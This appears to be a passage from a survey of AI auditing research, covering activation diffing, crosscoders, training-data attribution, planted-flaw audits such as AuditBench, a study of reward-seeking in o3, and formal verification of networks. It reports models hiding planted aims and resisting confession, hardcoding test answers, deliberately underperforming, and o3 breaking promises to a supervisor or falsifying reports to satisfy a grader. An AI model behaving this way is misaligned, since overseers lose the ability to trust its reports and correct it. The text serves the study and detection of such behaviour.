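*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple version. The researchers ran a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activations h at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference at each position j:

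$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

They converted this average difference into the tokens it most resembled. They also added it to the model's activations while the model generated text, which exaggerated the changes from fine-tuning. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, through the subliminal learning described earlier. For that model, the average difference produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

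The researchers also had AI agents try to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. An agent given the activation differences identified the general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

A crosscoder compares two models feature by feature. It is a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for both models, in which each feature i has a direction in model A and another in model B. The relative length of these directions shows which model uses the feature:

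$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only A does. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model uses, because training favours features that help rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the feature list for each model.

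Their method also works on models from different companies. When they compared a Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model from Alibaba, they found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Changing the strength of the second feature turned Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics on or off. In an artificial test with known differences, the method found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the false alarms because missing a danger is worse than making an unnecessary check. They also suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before release, but they did not test this.

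If there is no suitable predecessor, investigators can compare the model with several others. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers had secretly trained to promote, for example, a fictional brand of dessert. After subtracting what a panel of reference models could explain, the researchers found features that named the planted aim and were 5 to 22 times as active when the model was pursuing it. But they had made sure that no model on the panel shared the aim. A fault that was also in the reference models would be subtracted too, as in OpGuard's comparison of training runs.

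### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

OpenAI could trace the creature words by searching for them, but most faults aren't tied to a particular word. In principle, investigators can calculate how each training example's gradient would have affected a behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this works poorly for large models because the influence of one example is spread so thinly over the parameters that noise obscures it.

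Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, worked with activations instead. They studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. In its preference training, the model saw 378,341 pairs of answers and learned to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. The tracing method has three steps:

1. Find a prompt that the model answers differently before and after this training. Feed both answers to the earlier version, average the activations for each, and subtract the old answer's average from the new one's. The result, v, is the direction in which the behaviour changed.
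2. Do the same for every training pair d, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the accepted one's. The result, v_d, is the direction in which that pair pushes the model.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely the two directions agree:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert v_d \rVert}$$

Xiao and Aranguri could find behaviours without knowing beforehand what to look for. They calculated the scores for a random sample of real user prompts and training pairs, then grouped those with similar scores. One group showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and another that it had learned to answer "Hi" at greater length. A third contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one fulfilled. Some of these requests ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Without the instruction, the later version usually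 refused too. Safety tests normally pose harmful requests without such instructions, so they would miss this behaviour.

The training pairs in the third group explained the fault. OLMo's developers had collected answers from 20 language models, used GPT-4o to grade them, and accepted the answer with the highest grade. In some pairs, that answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one was a refusal.

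To test this explanation, Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent, to 2.9 percent, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers cut it by 78 percent, to 1.7 percent. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30. A method based on gradients cost $320 and having a language model judge every pair cost $500, and both reduced the rate of harmful answers less.

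Retraining gives much stronger evidence than the ranking alone, but it is expensive, so the researchers tested only one behaviour this way. More than a third of the harmful answers remained after they removed about 8 percent of the data, so the ranking had not captured every cause.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers test whether such tools help people find faults by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to look for it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high rewards by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal that aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim. In a similar exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues concluded that talking to models was not enough to identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests. Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an exercise once they know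 the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russian interests. Of the four models they made for each behaviour (56 in all), two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. They then trained each pair against confessing, using weaker training for one model and stronger training for the other.

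The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and write its system prompt. In most trials it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the search succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts for continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
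| Varied prompts with the start of the answer fixed | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by prompting the model rather than looking inside it. They take the model out of its usual role as an assistant or insert text as if the model had written it, and a helper model writes many different prompts for them. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques gave no benefit. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it.

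Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. In one of the models with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

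The agent did not always reach the right conclusion from good evidence. Some models wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports one test of this, in which an automated auditor read 50 answers from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor reached the correct conclusion, that nothing had been planted, in only 8 percent of trials. With two other prompts, it did so in about half. Its false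 reports usually described something vague, such as a wish to keep users engaged.

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, as is a red team's failure. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 22 percent for the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Suppose an audit finds a certain kind of flaw in 22 percent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If a model had a 50 percent chance of having the flaw before the audit, it still has a 44 percent chance after a clean result. If the audit would find the flaw 87 percent of the time, the chance falls to 12 percent. Even developers who have measured their audit's success rate on planted flaws have to guess which of those flaws resemble the ones they fear.

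### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. The study of activation differences found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a strong trace even when a model reads unrelated text, probably because all the fine-tuning examples have something in common. Mixing in ordinary text during fine-tuning removed most of the trace. A natural fault usually comes from broad, varied training and may leave no trace of this kind. Tools such as Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, may therefore work less well on ordinary models. Planted flaws can also be harder to find when the model has been trained to hide them, which a model that picked up a bad habit by accident may never have learned to do.

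In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising answers to prompts that came mostly from real user conversations, then edited the prompts to find out which details affected the answers. For example, Google's Gemma model gave the wrong range for a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

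The researchers then gave an agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or for agents from any of the three companies, even after hours of automated tuning. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

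This is a serious warning about results from planted flaws, but the tools may still be useful. The agents could read activations but not change them, and predicting the effect of an edit is different from noticing a hidden aim. Xiao and Aranguri used activations to find the fault in OLMo 2, which was also natural. They could check their explanation because they had an earlier version of the model, the training data and the means to retrain.

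### Copies with opposite beliefs

A model may behave well because it has learned to do what its developers want, or because it has learned to do whatever earns a high score. As long as the score rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behaviour, just as seeking the coin and running right did in CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two explanations by changing what models believed about the score. In the study, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

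Models sometimes seek reward openly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But prompts are an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking, because a model may discount what the prompt says or detect that it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that described what the grader and other parties preferred, but never how an AI model responded.

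Teaching one preference is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one feature, such as double quotation marks, and another party prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that have the feature, and R₂ is the share of the second copy's, the measure is

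$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log odds make changes near 0 or 100 percent comparable with changes in the middle. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 50 to 67 percent.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. During that training, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

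The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader increased on average from the earliest version to the latest. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Conflicts between parties other than the grader had much less effect.

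The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
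| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest, but believing that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it from breaking the promise. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might think the model valued honesty for its own sake. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

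The trend comes from one training run of one model family, and from mostly short programming tasks. It does not show how the released o3, which had safety training, would behave. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations for the trend and found none adequate. They needed many attempts to write documents that worked, and models did not always recall the documents' content during a task. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, it could be because the model does not seek reward or because the documents did not work. A more capable model might also recognise that the beliefs were implanted and hide its preferences.

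### What a proof can cover

Formal verification goes further than any search, because it can prove that a network has no failure of a given kind within a given set of inputs. The annual competition for verification tools defines each problem by a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. For an image classifier F and a photograph x₀ that it labels as a cat, the property might be

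$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x) = \text{cat}$$

In words, if no pixel changes by more than ε, the label stays the same. Even a small photograph has far too many such variations to test one by one. A verification tool either proves the property for all of them or produces a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

A tiny network shows how this works. Suppose its input x lies between 0 and 1 and its output is

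$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5)$$

and the owner wants a proof that y never exceeds 0.6. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so these limits alone allow y to be as high as 1. The tool therefore splits the problem. When x is below 0.5, the second term is zero, so y equals x and stays below 0.5. Otherwise y is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. This completes the proof. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines much better limits with the same kind of splitting.

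Each unit that may be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce about a billion. Good limits rule out most cases at once, but large networks remain difficult. The 2026 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth of the size of the OLMo 2 model that Xiao and Aranguri retrained. The set of inputs also matters. A tool may be able to prove a property for tiny changes to one photograph but have no chance of proving it for all photographs. Progress is also hard to judge from the number of entrants or tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 25 benchmarks for the previous competition, and the field grew to 13 tools a year later.

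A correct proof usually describes an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, but the real network rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions tolerated small numerical errors, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The organisers now check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere. A proof also does not cover faults in a serving stack, such as a sampler that drops the most probable token.

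The larger obstacle is writing the specification. The property above does not cover other photographs of cats, and nobody can write a condition that covers exactly the images that show a cat. A condition for a helpful answer is even harder to write. Some partial requirements are precise enough, such as the clinicians' rule that predicted survival must never rise as a tumour's stage gets worse. This rule compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's old specification language could not express but its 2026 replacement can. However, a network can satisfy every rule its designers wrote and still fail at something they left out, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did.
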